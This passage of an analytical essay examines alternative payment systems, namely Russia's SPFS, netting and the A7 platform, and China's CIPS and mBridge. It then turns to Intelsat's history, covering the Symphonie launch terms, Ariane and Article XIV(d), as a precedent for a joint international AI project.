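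For a bank already under sanctions, L is close to zero. OFAC reports that sanctioned Iranian banks have joined, and in early 2025 the head of Iran's central bank described SPFS and SEPAM, Iran's own messaging system, as practically unified. Re: Russia considers this link the most significant event in the history of SPFS, but more important to Iran than to Russia. The sanctions thus leave SPFS with the members least connected to the rest of the world.

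The EU has carried out its threat against a small number of banks. In October 2025 it listed four from Belarus and Kazakhstan for their links to Russian messaging and payment systems. In April 2026 it listed four more, in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, for connecting to SPFS or seriously undermining sanctions in other ways. It also removed five other foreign institutions from its list after they promised to stop the activities in question, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). A foreign bank can evidently recover its European business if it complies. In July the EU listed another Kyrgyz bank because of its connection to SPFS (EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*) and removed a bank in Azerbaijan.

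It is harder to show that these sanctions caused SPFS to stop growing. Recruitment had slowed by 2024, but the EU did not act until the middle of that year. The banks most interested in Russian business may have joined first. But in December 2023 the United States had already threatened foreign banks that served Russia's war economy, and that threat could also have discouraged them from joining.

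To protect SPFS members, the Bank of Russia took down the public list of their names in April 2022 and now shows it only to users. But this secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because a bank outside the network cannot see which of its customers' trading partners it could reach by joining.

### Netting and A7

Russia has since come to rely on methods that need fewer cross-border bank payments. In February 2026 roubles made up 60 per cent of its foreign trade payments and the currencies of "unfriendly" countries 13.1 per cent, according to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026). Re: Russia attributes the growth in the rouble's share largely to netting, and does not take it as evidence that foreigners want roubles.

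Suppose that a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company the equivalent of $1 million, and that a Russian importer owes a Chinese factory the same amount. An intermediary arranges for the refinery to pay the factory in yuan inside China and for the importer to pay the oil company in roubles inside Russia. Both debts disappear without any money crossing the border. If Russian firms are owed X and owe M, netting can settle at most the smaller of the two, and the difference,

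|X − M|,

must still cross the border in some other way or stay abroad. Russia usually exports more than it imports, so exporters can be left with money in China or elsewhere that they have trouble bringing home.

The head of Russia's financial monitoring agency told Putin that these payments take only a few days and cost about as much as ordinary SWIFT transfers. But he was reporting his own government's success, and Re: Russia itself describes the wider system of workarounds as increasingly expensive. According to the EEAS, the EU banned netting with Russian agents in April 2026, though it can enforce the ban only against firms within its reach.

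The most prominent of the new channels is A7, a payment platform linked to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, and to Promsvyazbank (PSB), a sanctioned state bank that serves the defence industry. By December 2025 A7 handled nearly 19 per cent of Russian companies' foreign deals, according to Financial Times reporting cited in www1.ru's *Monopoly Money* (2026). Eliza Thomas, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, found A7's figures hard to verify but plausible. PSB put A7's volume at about $98 billion for the first half of 2025. That would be 28 per cent of Russia's foreign trade for the period, based on annual trade of $700 billion, so the PSB figure and the 19 per cent share probably measure different things.

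A7 does not disclose how it settles payments, but part of the system is A7A5, a digital token meant to be worth one rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues the token, and deposits at PSB back it. Holders can transfer it without a correspondent bank and exchange it for other digital currencies. *Russia's ruble stablecoin has turned over $140bn since launch* (Aris, 2026) reports that PSB's chief executive, Pyotr Fradkov, put the token's turnover at nearly $140 billion since February 2025. Turnover is a poor measure of trade, because the same token can change hands many times during one payment.

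A7 also still needs banks, because most suppliers want money in a bank account. In October 2026 it introduced a service that lets customers pay bills with digital assets while the recipients get ordinary bank transfers, according to Sputnik's *Russia's A7 Unveils First Global Service Set to Transform Global Payments Market* (2026). A bank that discovers where the money came from may refuse to make the transfer. The EU has banned transactions in A7A5 and sanctioned its issuer, and in July 2026 it sanctioned four more people or firms connected with A7, including some involved in its expansion into Africa. Unlike SPFS, however, A7 doesn't require the foreign supplier's bank to join anything, and it can route a payment through a new intermediary when an old one comes under sanctions.

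### Remaining dependence

In The Guardian Nigeria's *The state task must be economically viable*, Fradkov points out that a country can switch from the dollar to the rouble or the yuan and still depend on foreign banks' compliance departments and foreign supplies of money. He was promoting A7 as the solution, though A7 has the same problem at the recipient's end.

SPFS could not counter the most damaging sanctions of 2022. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from dollars and euros. Sending messages over a different network could not release the reserves or restore access to those currencies. The success of netting and digital tokens as workarounds was not a success for SPFS either, because both were designed to avoid the bank accounts on which it depends.

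The government still promotes SPFS abroad. In October 2026 Putin urged African states to use it and proposed that Russian and African banks open branches in each other's countries, according to Interfax's *Russia Urges Africa to Switch to Alternative Mechanisms for Transmitting Financial Information* (2026). Branches would help because an African bank with a branch in Moscow could hold accounts there and settle payments on its own books. Russian law has allowed foreign banks to open branches since September 2025, but none had done so.

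For most of its trade outside the rouble, Russia now depends on China, whose currency and banks do much of what dollars and Western banks used to do. Re: Russia judges this dependence far greater than the country's earlier reliance on the Western financial system. The difference is hard to measure, but Russia certainly has fewer alternatives than before 2022. Large Chinese state banks generally refuse Russian business for fear of American sanctions, and smaller ones demand high fees or collateral. Some Russian banks can also use China's system for clearing yuan, but only through Chinese banks that can turn them away.

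## CIPS: China's yuan payment system

China's central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) on 8 October 2015. CIPS carries payment messages and moves the money, for payments in yuan and, since 2021, in Hong Kong dollars. It is a more complete duplicate than Russia's SPFS, which carries messages but can't move money. A payment through CIPS can reach a foreign supplier without any American bank handling it, but this is useful only to firms willing to be paid in yuan.

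### How a yuan payment clears

A company in Shanghai operates CIPS. Direct participants have accounts with the system, and indirect participants, which have no accounts, must send their payments through a direct participant. The direct participants own part of the company, but Campbell (2023), in *The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System*, considers it a government agency in practice because most of them are state-owned banks and senior officials have held posts in the company and the central bank at the same time.

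Suppose that a Kenyan importer owes a Chinese factory one million yuan, and that the importer's bank in Nairobi is an indirect participant:

1. The Kenyan bank debits the importer's account. It keeps yuan at a direct participant, for example a large Chinese bank, and sends that bank an instruction to pay, usually over SWIFT.
2. The direct participant debits the Kenyan bank's yuan account and sends a CIPS message.
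3. CIPS lowers the direct participant's balance by one million yuan and raises the balance of the factory's bank.
4. The factory's bank credits the factory.

The balances in the third step come from a common pool. Each morning, direct participants pay a minimum amount into an account that CIPS holds in China's domestic system for large payments. CIPS records each participant's share of the pool during the day and returns what is left in the evening. The money stays in China's own payment system, just as the dollars in the earlier example stayed on the books of institutions under American law.

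At first, CIPS settled every payment individually. Since 2018 it has also offered net settlement at fixed times, which ties up less money because banks can offset what they owe one another, as on CHIPS.

### Messages that still go through SWIFT

CIPS has its own messages, written in Chinese or English, that follow the same public standard as SWIFT's. Its software can also read SWIFT messages, so a bank can join without changing how it writes instructions. Direct participants can pay each other using only CIPS messages. Indirect participants generally use SWIFT to reach their direct participant, as Finextra's *A global player as a financial messaging network* explains.

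The usual estimate is that 80 per cent of CIPS payments come with a SWIFT message. Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, dates this figure to 2022 in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*. He thinks the share has fallen, because the number of direct participants has grown from 139 to 193 since 2024. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the new participants may not account for much of the traffic. In mid-2026 the research firm FXC Intelligence still described CIPS as relying on SWIFT for a large proportion of its transactions.

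The yuan's share of world payments gives another rough indication. SWIFT put it at 3.26 per cent by value in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). In October the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, gave a figure of 6 to 7 per cent, as Ding (2026) reports in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*. Pan included payments through CIPS and through banks' internal systems. If both figures are right, SWIFT's data miss about half of yuan payments by value:

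1 − 3.26 / 6.5 ≈ 0.5

This is not the share of CIPS payments that avoid SWIFT, because a transfer inside a single bank never needed SWIFT. Pan's figure would also exaggerate the yuan's importance if it left out internal transfers in dollars and euros. The figure is still consistent with Steil's view that much yuan business is now invisible to SWIFT, and therefore to governments that obtain its records.

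If SWIFT disconnected China's banks, direct participants in CIPS could still pay one another. The more than 1,600 indirect participants would have greater difficulty because they would need another way to send their instructions. CIPS sells its own messaging terminal for this, and about 2,100 banks and companies had adopted its terminal products by 2022. Some disruption would be likely, but the system would probably keep running.

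### Plans older than the 2014 sanctions

China's central bank started work on CIPS early in 2012, when nobody was threatening Russia with exclusion from SWIFT, and the system opened in 2015. Some accounts nevertheless present it as a reaction to the Western sanctions on Russia over Crimea. Euromoney's *China’s CIPS trapped in Swift’s shadow* mistakenly dates the start of the project to 2015, a year after the annexation.

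As early as 2010, a Chinese academic, Hu Bo, recommended a dedicated system for cross-border yuan payments, a proposal Campbell describes in detail. Hu's main complaint was that existing payments passed through too many banks, which made them slow, expensive and hard for the central bank to monitor. Hu also cited American surveillance of SWIFT's records, exposed in 2006, as a security risk. Concern about who controlled the shared infrastructure was therefore present from the beginning, but it was more about surveillance than exclusion. The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT in March 2012 came too late to explain the proposal, though it may have encouraged the people who were starting to build the new system.

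China's official reason for building CIPS was to get the yuan used more widely abroad. *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (García Herrero, 2026) dates the country's push to price and settle its own trade in yuan to 2010. Officials would have had reasons to keep quiet about a fear of sanctions, so their statements alone prove little. But a country that wants foreigners to use its currency needs an efficient way to clear it, whether or not anyone threatens it, and Hu took the American clearing house CHIPS as one of the models. The first direct participants included Citibank, Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas, and a government mainly trying to escape American sanctions would have been unlikely to start with an American bank.

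The threat of exclusion became more important later. García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes that Chinese policymakers studied the 2014 sanctions closely. She considers the disconnection of Russian banks in March 2022 the turning point for outside interest in CIPS. Chinese officials now mention security openly. In 2026 Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, listed financial security among the purposes of the country's cross-border payment system, according to Xinhua. China would almost certainly have built something like CIPS anyway, but fear of sanctions probably explains some of its later efforts to recruit foreign banks.

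### Participants and volumes

The table's figures for the launch and the end of 2025 come from Zhou's *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (2026). Later figures are from FXC Intelligence, National Business Daily's *Yuan Cross-Border Payment System Continues to Expand* (2026) and Xinhua.

| Date | Direct participants | Indirect participants |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2015 | 19 | 176 |
| End of 2025 | 193 | 1,573 |
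| End of March 2026 | 194 | 1,597 |
| End of June 2026 | 210 | 1,619 |
| End of August 2026 | 211 | 1,642 |

Eleven more foreign banks signed up as direct participants on 8 September, according to CRI's *CIPS Signs Agreements With 11 Foreign Banks* (2026). Joining has been easier since February 2026, when new rules let foreign banks hold their settlement funds with any qualified direct participant instead of only with a bank in mainland China.

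Membership is still concentrated in Asia. In early 2026, 35 per cent of indirect participants were in mainland China, 38 per cent elsewhere in Asia, 17 per cent in Europe and 5 per cent in Africa. Use was even more concentrated in 2020, when Africa, Latin America and Europe accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the value of payments, according to BOFIT (2021), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. That was before the sanctions of 2022, and use outside Asia has presumably grown since.

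The value of payments has grown quickly but unevenly. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from International Finance News's *Retail Payments Shrink, Cross-Border Settlement Strengthens* (2026), and the first-half comparison uses Central Banking's *China's cross-border clearing system expands to 189 countries*.

| Period | Trillion yuan | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | – |
| 2024 | 175 | over 40% |
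| 2025 | 180.2 | 3% |
| First half of 2026 | 100.9 | 12% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 61.3 | 35% |

CIPS transactions totaled 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation in ifeng's *CIPS Transactions Reach Record 182.8 Trillion Yuan in First Ten Months* (2026).

These totals are a poor measure of trade. ifeng also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that bond investment makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions, more than any other use. Foreigners create payments when they sell Chinese bonds as well as when they buy them, so payments can rise while foreigners reduce their yuan assets. García Herrero reports that foreign holdings of bonds in mainland China had fallen 28 per cent from their peak, to about 3.2 trillion yuan, by June 2026.

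### Yuan clearing compared with dollar clearing

CIPS does the same job as the American system CHIPS. Comparisons with SWIFT are common but not very informative, because SWIFT moves no money and many of its messages do not concern payments. SWIFT connects more than 11,500 institutions and carries over 40 million messages a day, while CIPS handled about 36,000 transactions a day in March 2026.

CHIPS has only 43 members, but they settle $1.8 trillion a day, according to Euromoney. CIPS averaged 920.5 billion yuan a day in March 2026, its record month at the time, or $133.5 billion. That is

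133.5 / 1,800 = 7.4 per cent

of the CHIPS figure, and CHIPS is only one of the two main systems for large dollar payments. The comparison also shows how little the number of participants matters, since CHIPS moves 13 times as much money with a small fraction of the members. A few banks with large balances and many customers are more valuable to a clearing system than hundreds of small ones.

All 43 members of CHIPS have offices in the United States and must obey American law, so the US government can easily find and punish a bank that clears a forbidden payment. China has comparable power over CIPS, so a state that moves its trade from dollars to yuan puts its payments under Chinese control instead of American control.

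### The war in Iran

The first sign that CIPS might be used to avoid sanctions on a large scale came in March 2026. After the United States attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and began charging a toll in yuan, as Gambrell and Rising (2026) report in *Iran is already charging a toll, in Yuan, for oil*. The average daily value of CIPS payments rose to 920.5 billion yuan in March, 20 per cent more than a year earlier, then fell to 674 billion in May.

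Steil, in *What the Iran War Tells Us About the Dollar's Vulnerability*, attributes the rise to the war. He points out that shares in CNPC Capital jumped at the same time. CNPC Capital is the main owner of Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank under American sanctions. Payments and the share price both fell after the ceasefire announcement of 7 April. Steil concludes that firms turned to the yuan when American sanctions became more threatening and went back to the dollar when they could.

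The timing is suggestive, but the sums are too large for Iranian business alone. A 20 per cent rise to 920.5 billion yuan means an increase of

920.5 − 920.5 / 1.2 = 153 billion yuan,

or about $22 billion a day. Iran reportedly charged up to $2 million per voyage. If a hundred ships a day had paid the maximum, the tolls would have come to $200 million, less than 1 per cent of the increase. Oil exports of two million barrels a day at $100 each would have added another $200 million. One sale can produce several payments, and other Gulf trade may have moved to yuan as well, but most of the extra money must have come from somewhere else.

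The Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran’s toll booth* (2026) is similarly cautious, noting that the data do not show Iranian oil payments moving through CIPS. FXC Intelligence quotes Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, who offers more ordinary explanations, including the yuan's stability and the growing number of participants.

Later figures also weaken the case that the war explains the increase. Payments in the second quarter were only 1.6 per cent below those in the first. In the third quarter they came to 61.3 trillion yuan over roughly 66 working days, or about 930 billion a day, so the daily average for those three months matched the level at the height of the war. The war may have brought some business forward, but CIPS could reach that level without it.

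China offers Iran only a limited way around American sanctions. It buys over 80 per cent of Iran's seaborne oil exports, and its refiners often pay through intermediaries and banks that avoid the dollar. The yuan stay in controlled accounts, which Iran can use mainly to pay Chinese contractors or buy imports, and it has little freedom to spend the money outside China. Like Russia, Iran has become more dependent on a single country whose banks could refuse its business.

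### Why the yuan remains a minor currency

CIPS can process far more yuan payments than firms outside China want to make. China accounts for about 19 per cent of the world economy, but the yuan makes up only about 2 per cent of central banks' reserves. Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2026) puts the yuan's share of payments in January at 3.13 per cent, but only 2.42 per cent excluding payments within the euro area.

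Capital controls are one reason the yuan isn't used more widely. China limits the movement of money across its border, so a foreign investor who buys yuan assets can't be sure of selling them and taking the money out in a crisis. After a surprise devaluation in August 2015, large sums left the country, and the government tightened its controls. The central bank's reserves eventually fell by $1 trillion from their 2014 peak of about $4 trillion. By September 2017 the yuan's share of payments had dropped to 1.85 per cent, according to a South China Morning Post report by He. CIPS had been running for almost two years by then, but a better payment system had not made up for the difficulty of getting money out.

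China's trade surplus adds to the problem. The United States supplies the world with dollars by importing more than it exports. China does the reverse, so foreigners must borrow much of their yuan from Chinese lenders. García Herrero calls this a "closed loop", in which Chinese institutions issue yuan debt, buy most of it themselves and clear the payments. Outsiders would find such a loop hard to disrupt, but it cannot grow very far unless foreigners want to hold yuan. Fair Observer's *China’s Use of Renminbi and CIPS Challenges US Dollar but Falls Short* (2026) likewise argues that the dollar's position rests on safe assets and deep markets, which a new payment channel does not provide.

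Fear of American sanctions also limits foreign banks' use of CIPS. Joining CIPS does not appear to carry the same risk as joining SPFS, and several large Western banks are members. But members can still refuse particular payments, as big Chinese banks have done with Russian business. Sanctioned trade therefore tends to go through banks with little dollar business left to lose, such as Bank of Kunlun.

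The CIPS rules that took effect in February 2026 support the simultaneous exchange of yuan for foreign currency, which protects each side against paying and getting nothing back. Campbell warns that handling a foreign currency would expose CIPS itself to sanctions from the country that issues it.

### CIPS as insurance

This does not mean that CIPS has failed. Yuan payments accounted for about 30 per cent of China's goods trade in 2026, up from 13 per cent in 2019. If China lost access to dollar clearing, it would have to find new arrangements for most of the remaining trade, but it would be much better off than if none of its trade were paid for in yuan.

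The insurance formula shows why this may be enough. China's goods trade is worth roughly $6 trillion a year. Suppose, as in the Russian example, that a cutoff would add 1 per cent to its cost, or $60 billion. With a replacement share of 30 per cent and a chance of a cutoff of only 1 per cent a year, CIPS would be worth

0.01 × 0.3 × $60 billion = $180 million a year.

China does not seem to have published the cost of CIPS, but like SPFS, it should be far cheaper than a satellite constellation. Much of the spending would be worthwhile for ordinary trade anyway, so only the extra cost of making the system independent counts as insurance against exclusion.

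The formula may even understate the value. Campbell argues that an alternative to SWIFT makes sanctions less effective and so perhaps less likely. If p₀ is the yearly chance of a cutoff without CIPS and p₁ the chance with it, the yearly gain is

(p₀ − p₁ × (1 − r)) × V.

If CIPS lowered the chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, the gain would be $264 million a year instead of $180 million. Nobody can measure such an effect, and CIPS could instead raise the chance if the United States saw the yuan's growth as a reason to act early. Campbell also expects the option of leaving SWIFT to give China more influence in debates there.

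CIPS is more dependable insurance than a system kept in reserve because banks use it regularly and have already signed contracts, tested the software and trained their staff. It handled 1.22 trillion yuan on a single day in April 2026, about 70 per cent more than its daily average in 2025, so it evidently had spare capacity. Membership is also a cheap hedge for foreign banks that do business with China. First Abu Dhabi Bank became a direct participant in mid-2025, months before the war made yuan payments in the Gulf more attractive.

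Chinese banks, companies and public bodies owned more than $8 trillion of assets abroad at the end of 2024. CIPS could not, however, release any of these that Western governments froze, just as SPFS could not release Russia's frozen reserves.

### Digital yuan and mBridge

China is also developing ways to pay that bypass the accounts banks hold with one another. The best known is mBridge, a platform on which central banks issue digital versions of their currencies. A bank in Thailand can use it to pay one in the United Arab Emirates directly, without a correspondent bank in New York or a SWIFT message. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, originally helped develop the platform. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia take part.

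By early 2026 mBridge had processed more than 4,000 transactions worth $55.49 billion, according to the Atlantic Council. That total is less than half of what CIPS handled on an average day in March 2026. The digital yuan accounted for 95.3 per cent of the value, although the platform was designed for several currencies. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates made its first government payment in digital dirhams over the platform, partly to prepare for trade in oil and other commodities.

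The Atlantic Council reports that G7 finance officials believe participants may have used mBridge during the Iran war. There is no public evidence that they used it for Iranian trade, and Iran is not a member. But participants do not have to publish details of their payments, so the lack of evidence offers sanctions enforcers little reassurance.

China also has a platform entirely under its own control, the Cross-border e-CNY Transfer Services, which handles digital yuan at any hour and will run alongside CIPS. Li reports in *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* that in mid-2026 the central bank admitted a first group of 26 Chinese and foreign institutions as direct participants, including banks operating in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand.

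Both platforms remove intermediaries that the United States can pressure, but the receiving bank remains and may still have dollar business to protect. The platforms also don't give anyone a new reason to hold yuan. Early use of the digital currency also resembles García Herrero's closed loop. In Macau's first digital-currency trades, for example, the bank, the trading platform and the territory were all Chinese. Bank of China's Macau branch completed the trades on 30 November 2026 through China's official foreign exchange platform and settled them over mBridge, according to People's Daily's *Macau Completes First Digital Currency Trades* (2026).

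## Intelsat: a joint project whose members built their own systems

Russia and China duplicated payment networks that others ran. Intelsat's members owned their satellites jointly and voted on how to run them, but many still built rival systems despite signing a treaty meant to limit such systems. This makes Intelsat the closest precedent for a joint AI project, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes copying parts of it for such a project.

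Intelsat carried telephone calls and television between continents. The first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, but it soon became clear that cables could not keep up with demand. The United States led in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. Instead, in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build one with other countries.

The American motives were partly political. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986) lists among them sharing the cost and drawing developing countries away from a feared Soviet system. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) adds that foreign participation could keep the Soviet Union or Western Europe from setting up a competitor. Preventing duplicate systems was thus one purpose of the joint project from the start. Yet the 1962 law reserved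 America's right to create additional systems if the national interest required them.

### The interim agreement of 1964

Fourteen founding members signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964. Each owned a share of the system and voted in proportion to its expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. By Forethought's figures, this gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Later members could together receive at most 17 per cent, which came from the founders in proportion to their shares, and Forethought puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5 per cent. The figures don't quite fit together, because

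60.1 × (1 − 0.17) = 49.9.

Other accounts give an initial share of 61 per cent, which would make the minimum 50.6 per cent. Either way, the negotiators meant the United States to keep its majority, and Comsat managed the system.

The most important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. But for budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

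European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that their technology was not advanced enough. Their only alternative to joining was to keep using cables and radio. They therefore negotiated for the best terms they could get, which included free access to the project's inventions and technical data. This access could help them build the satellites they could not yet build alone.

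A dispute over whether members could build separate systems nearly stopped the talks. The Europeans wanted each member to be free to do so if its national interest required, while the United States wanted a single global system. The negotiators put the principle of a single system in the preamble and agreed to reopen the question in five years. According to Schwartz, they also reached an oral understanding that members would use only Intelsat satellites in the meantime.

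The technical argument for a single system weakened almost at once. Planners had thought they might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, a network that would have required worldwide cooperation to finance and schedule. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, showed that a geostationary satellite could do the job. A satellite at height h can reach places up to an angle θ away around the Earth, where

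cos θ = R / (R + h) = 6,400 / 42,400 ≈ 0.15

and R is the Earth's radius in kilometres. The angle is about 81 degrees, so one satellite covers some 162 degrees of longitude at the equator. Three can serve almost the whole world, but one is enough for Europe and Africa. A regional duplicate had become a project of one satellite and a spare.

### Symphonie and the American launch terms

France and West Germany were the first members to take advantage of this. In June 1967 they merged their national projects into Symphonie, a pair of satellites over the Atlantic that would cover Europe, most of Africa and parts of the Americas. Each satellite could carry two television channels or several hundred telephone calls, compared with 1,200 calls for the Intelsat satellites introduced in 1968. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie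 Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

The CIA thought that the two governments wanted to catch up with American industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain political influence. Firms outside the United States had received none of the work on Intelsat's first satellite, 3 per cent of it on the second generation and 6 per cent on the third. On the fourth they received between 28 and 37 per cent, which the CIA took as a sign that European experience was beginning to bring results. As with Galileo, the duplicate system brought its owners some benefit from the shared one before any of the duplicate's satellites had flown.

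Symphonie still needed a rocket, and only the United States and the Soviet Union could put such a satellite into geostationary orbit. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had approved a policy against helping other countries develop communications satellites outside Intelsat's rules. Three years later J. D. O'Connell, who ran telecommunications policy in the White House, defended this position by arguing that launch services were "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT" (O'Malley and O'Connell, 1968, *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*). He wanted to refuse any launch inconsistent with Intelsat's objectives.

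O'Connell's deputies and colleagues had trouble deciding which satellite systems the United States should help launch. Canada wanted an American launch for a domestic satellite. O'Malley warned that if the United States agreed, the Europeans would ask for the same help with a regional system and complain of discrimination if refused.

Archives show that on 31 October 1968 NASA replied to the French space agency with a conditional offer to launch Symphonie. The sequence was therefore more complicated than the simplest account, in which the United States refused to launch the satellite and Europe built its own rocket in response. A cable from the US embassy in Paris, in the same file as the reply, reports that the agency's director, Robert Aubinière, personally thought the reply good. A French foreign ministry official also called it favourable, but regretted the Americans' narrow definition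 of an "experimental" satellite, which seemed to exclude even regular government traffic.

The Americans had some reason to doubt the experimental label. According to the CIA, France and West Germany at first called Symphonie purely experimental, but within months their officials were privately describing it as the first stage of a working system. By 1969 France was asking how Washington would react if Symphonie carried traffic between African countries.

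For several years the launch terms made little difference, because France and West Germany planned to use a European rocket, Europa II. Its developer, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), never got it to work, so Symphonie flew from Cape Canaveral, in December 1974 and August 1975. Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended any hope of competing with Intelsat. The United States had restrained a duplicate system by attaching conditions to launches that France and West Germany could not get elsewhere.

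### The decision to build Ariane

On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries met in Brussels and approved the rocket that became Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the project to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without "a draconian non-compete clause". Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also mentions a "catch" that influenced European space decisions for years. The restriction they describe was real, though both companies descend from firms that profited from those decisions.

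This can't be the whole explanation, since Europe had been trying to build a satellite launcher since the early 1960s, before Symphonie existed. France considered a launcher necessary for any serious space policy, while Britain thought American rockets would be cheaper and better. This disagreement held up a common programme more than any doubt about American terms did. Sebesta (1995) recounts in *United States – European Space Cooperation in the Post-Apollo Programme* that at a July 1970 meeting, only France, West Germany and Belgium were willing to pay for long-term studies of a larger rocket before they knew what the United States would offer.

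American officials foresaw that restrictions might backfire. In March 1970 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, told a Senate committee that arbitrary limits on launches could encourage independent European efforts "on political rather than simply technical or economic grounds". A few months earlier he had invited Europe to join the programme that produced the space shuttle. The report on which he based his offer suggested an international arrangement to assure other countries of launches, but Sebesta notes that Paine would not explain what this meant when European officials asked. In October 1972, nine months before the vote in Brussels, President Richard Nixon announced a more restrictive launch policy.

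By then the Europeans had put a rough price on independence. In December 1971 the members of ESRO, the forerunner of the European Space Agency, agreed to use European rockets when available, provided that a launch cost no more than 125 per cent of the foreign price. Russo (1994), in *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)*, describes this as part of a wider compromise. By the logic of the insurance formula, with C as the foreign price, p the chance of a refusal and L the resulting loss, the premium is worth paying when

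p × L > 0.25 × C.

If a refusal would cost the satellite's owners five times the price of a launch, they should pay the premium when they think the chance of refusal is above 5 per cent. A European government could easily have estimated a higher chance for commercial satellites that might compete with Intelsat. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the rocket, which governments had to justify on other grounds.

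The American terms therefore probably affected when the Europeans agreed on Ariane and how many supported it, but they did not create the wish for a European rocket. Ariane first flew successfully on 24 December 1979. In June 1983 it launched the first satellite of a European regional system, and the United States could no longer protect Intelsat by withholding rockets.

### The permanent agreement and Article XIV(d)

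Negotiations on a permanent agreement began in February 1969, when Intelsat had 68 members. The United States asked members to promise not to build or use any other satellites for international public services. France led the states that wanted to allow regional systems and, according to O'Connell, had three in mind: one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia.

Behind the American position was a real problem with shared costs. Intelsat charged everyone the same price for the same service and had to cover its expenses. If F is the yearly cost of the satellites, which hardly varies with traffic, and U the total use, the price per unit is roughly

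P = F / U.

Suppose that Intelsat's system costs 100 and its members use 100 units, so each unit costs 1. If a region that uses 20 units leaves and the total cost stays the same, the price for the others rises to 100 / 80 = 1.25 per unit. Heavy users have the most to gain from satellites designed for their own needs, so if they left, the poorer members would pay the higher price. The CIA noted that governments could also subsidise a regional system, as France and West Germany were doing with Symphonie.

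The French foreign ministry official in the Paris cable answered the idea that regional systems were a special threat by pointing out that every geostationary satellite is regional, since it covers only part of the Earth. The United States had also weakened its case by planning domestic satellites outside Intelsat.

The outcome was the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which entered into force on 12 February 1973. Its preamble kept the aim of a "single global" system, but the agreement let members build others. Comsat lost its role as permanent manager, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The United States was still strong under the cap, because important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes and the other governors together would have only 60 per cent if the United States held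 the full 40. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares of the vote, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one.

Article XIV set different conditions for different kinds of separate system:

| Planned use | What the member had to do |
|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Consult the board on radio interference |
| International public services, under XIV(d) | Consult the assembly of all members on interference and "significant economic harm" |
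| Specialised services, such as weather observation | Consult the assembly on interference |
| National security only | Nothing |

Under Article XIV(d), the member had to consult the assembly before it built, bought or used the satellites. The assembly, in which each state had one vote, then had six months to give its findings, including whether the new system would hinder direct links between members through Intelsat.

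These findings were only recommendations. The United States had originally wanted the board to have binding authority, but Schwartz reports that by the 1980s Intelsat, the US government and the companies seeking approval agreed that members could lawfully disregard a negative finding. Disputes could go to binding arbitration, and the assembly could expel a member that broke its obligations. But expulsion was a weak threat against a large member, because Intelsat would have lost the traffic it was trying to protect, and a state with its own satellites would have suffered less than one without them. Any member could also leave on three months' notice.

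### The test of significant economic harm

The agreement did not define significant economic harm. Negotiators had chosen "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", which left later officials little to work with. In practice, Intelsat estimated its costs and prices with and without the traffic that the new system would carry. With the formula above, if T is the traffic lost, the rise in price is

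F / (U − T) − F / U.

Everything depended on T, which included only traffic that Intelsat would otherwise have carried or could soon carry. A member could therefore pass the test by showing that its calls would have gone by another route. Schwartz counts six separate international systems that had gone through the procedure by the mid-1980s, and Intelsat found no significant harm in any of them. These are five of the cases:

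| System | Year | A main reason for approval |
|---|---|---|
| European regional satellites | 1979 | Land lines already served the short distances involved |
| Palapa-A, for Indonesia and its neighbours | 1980 | Technical obstacles made use of Intelsat unlikely |
| Arabsat, for the Arab League | 1980 | The traffic would otherwise have gone over land |
| Algeria's use of a Soviet-led system | 1980 | Intelsat would lose little traffic |
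| US–Canada links on domestic satellites | 1982 | Intelsat would have been uneconomic for the customers |

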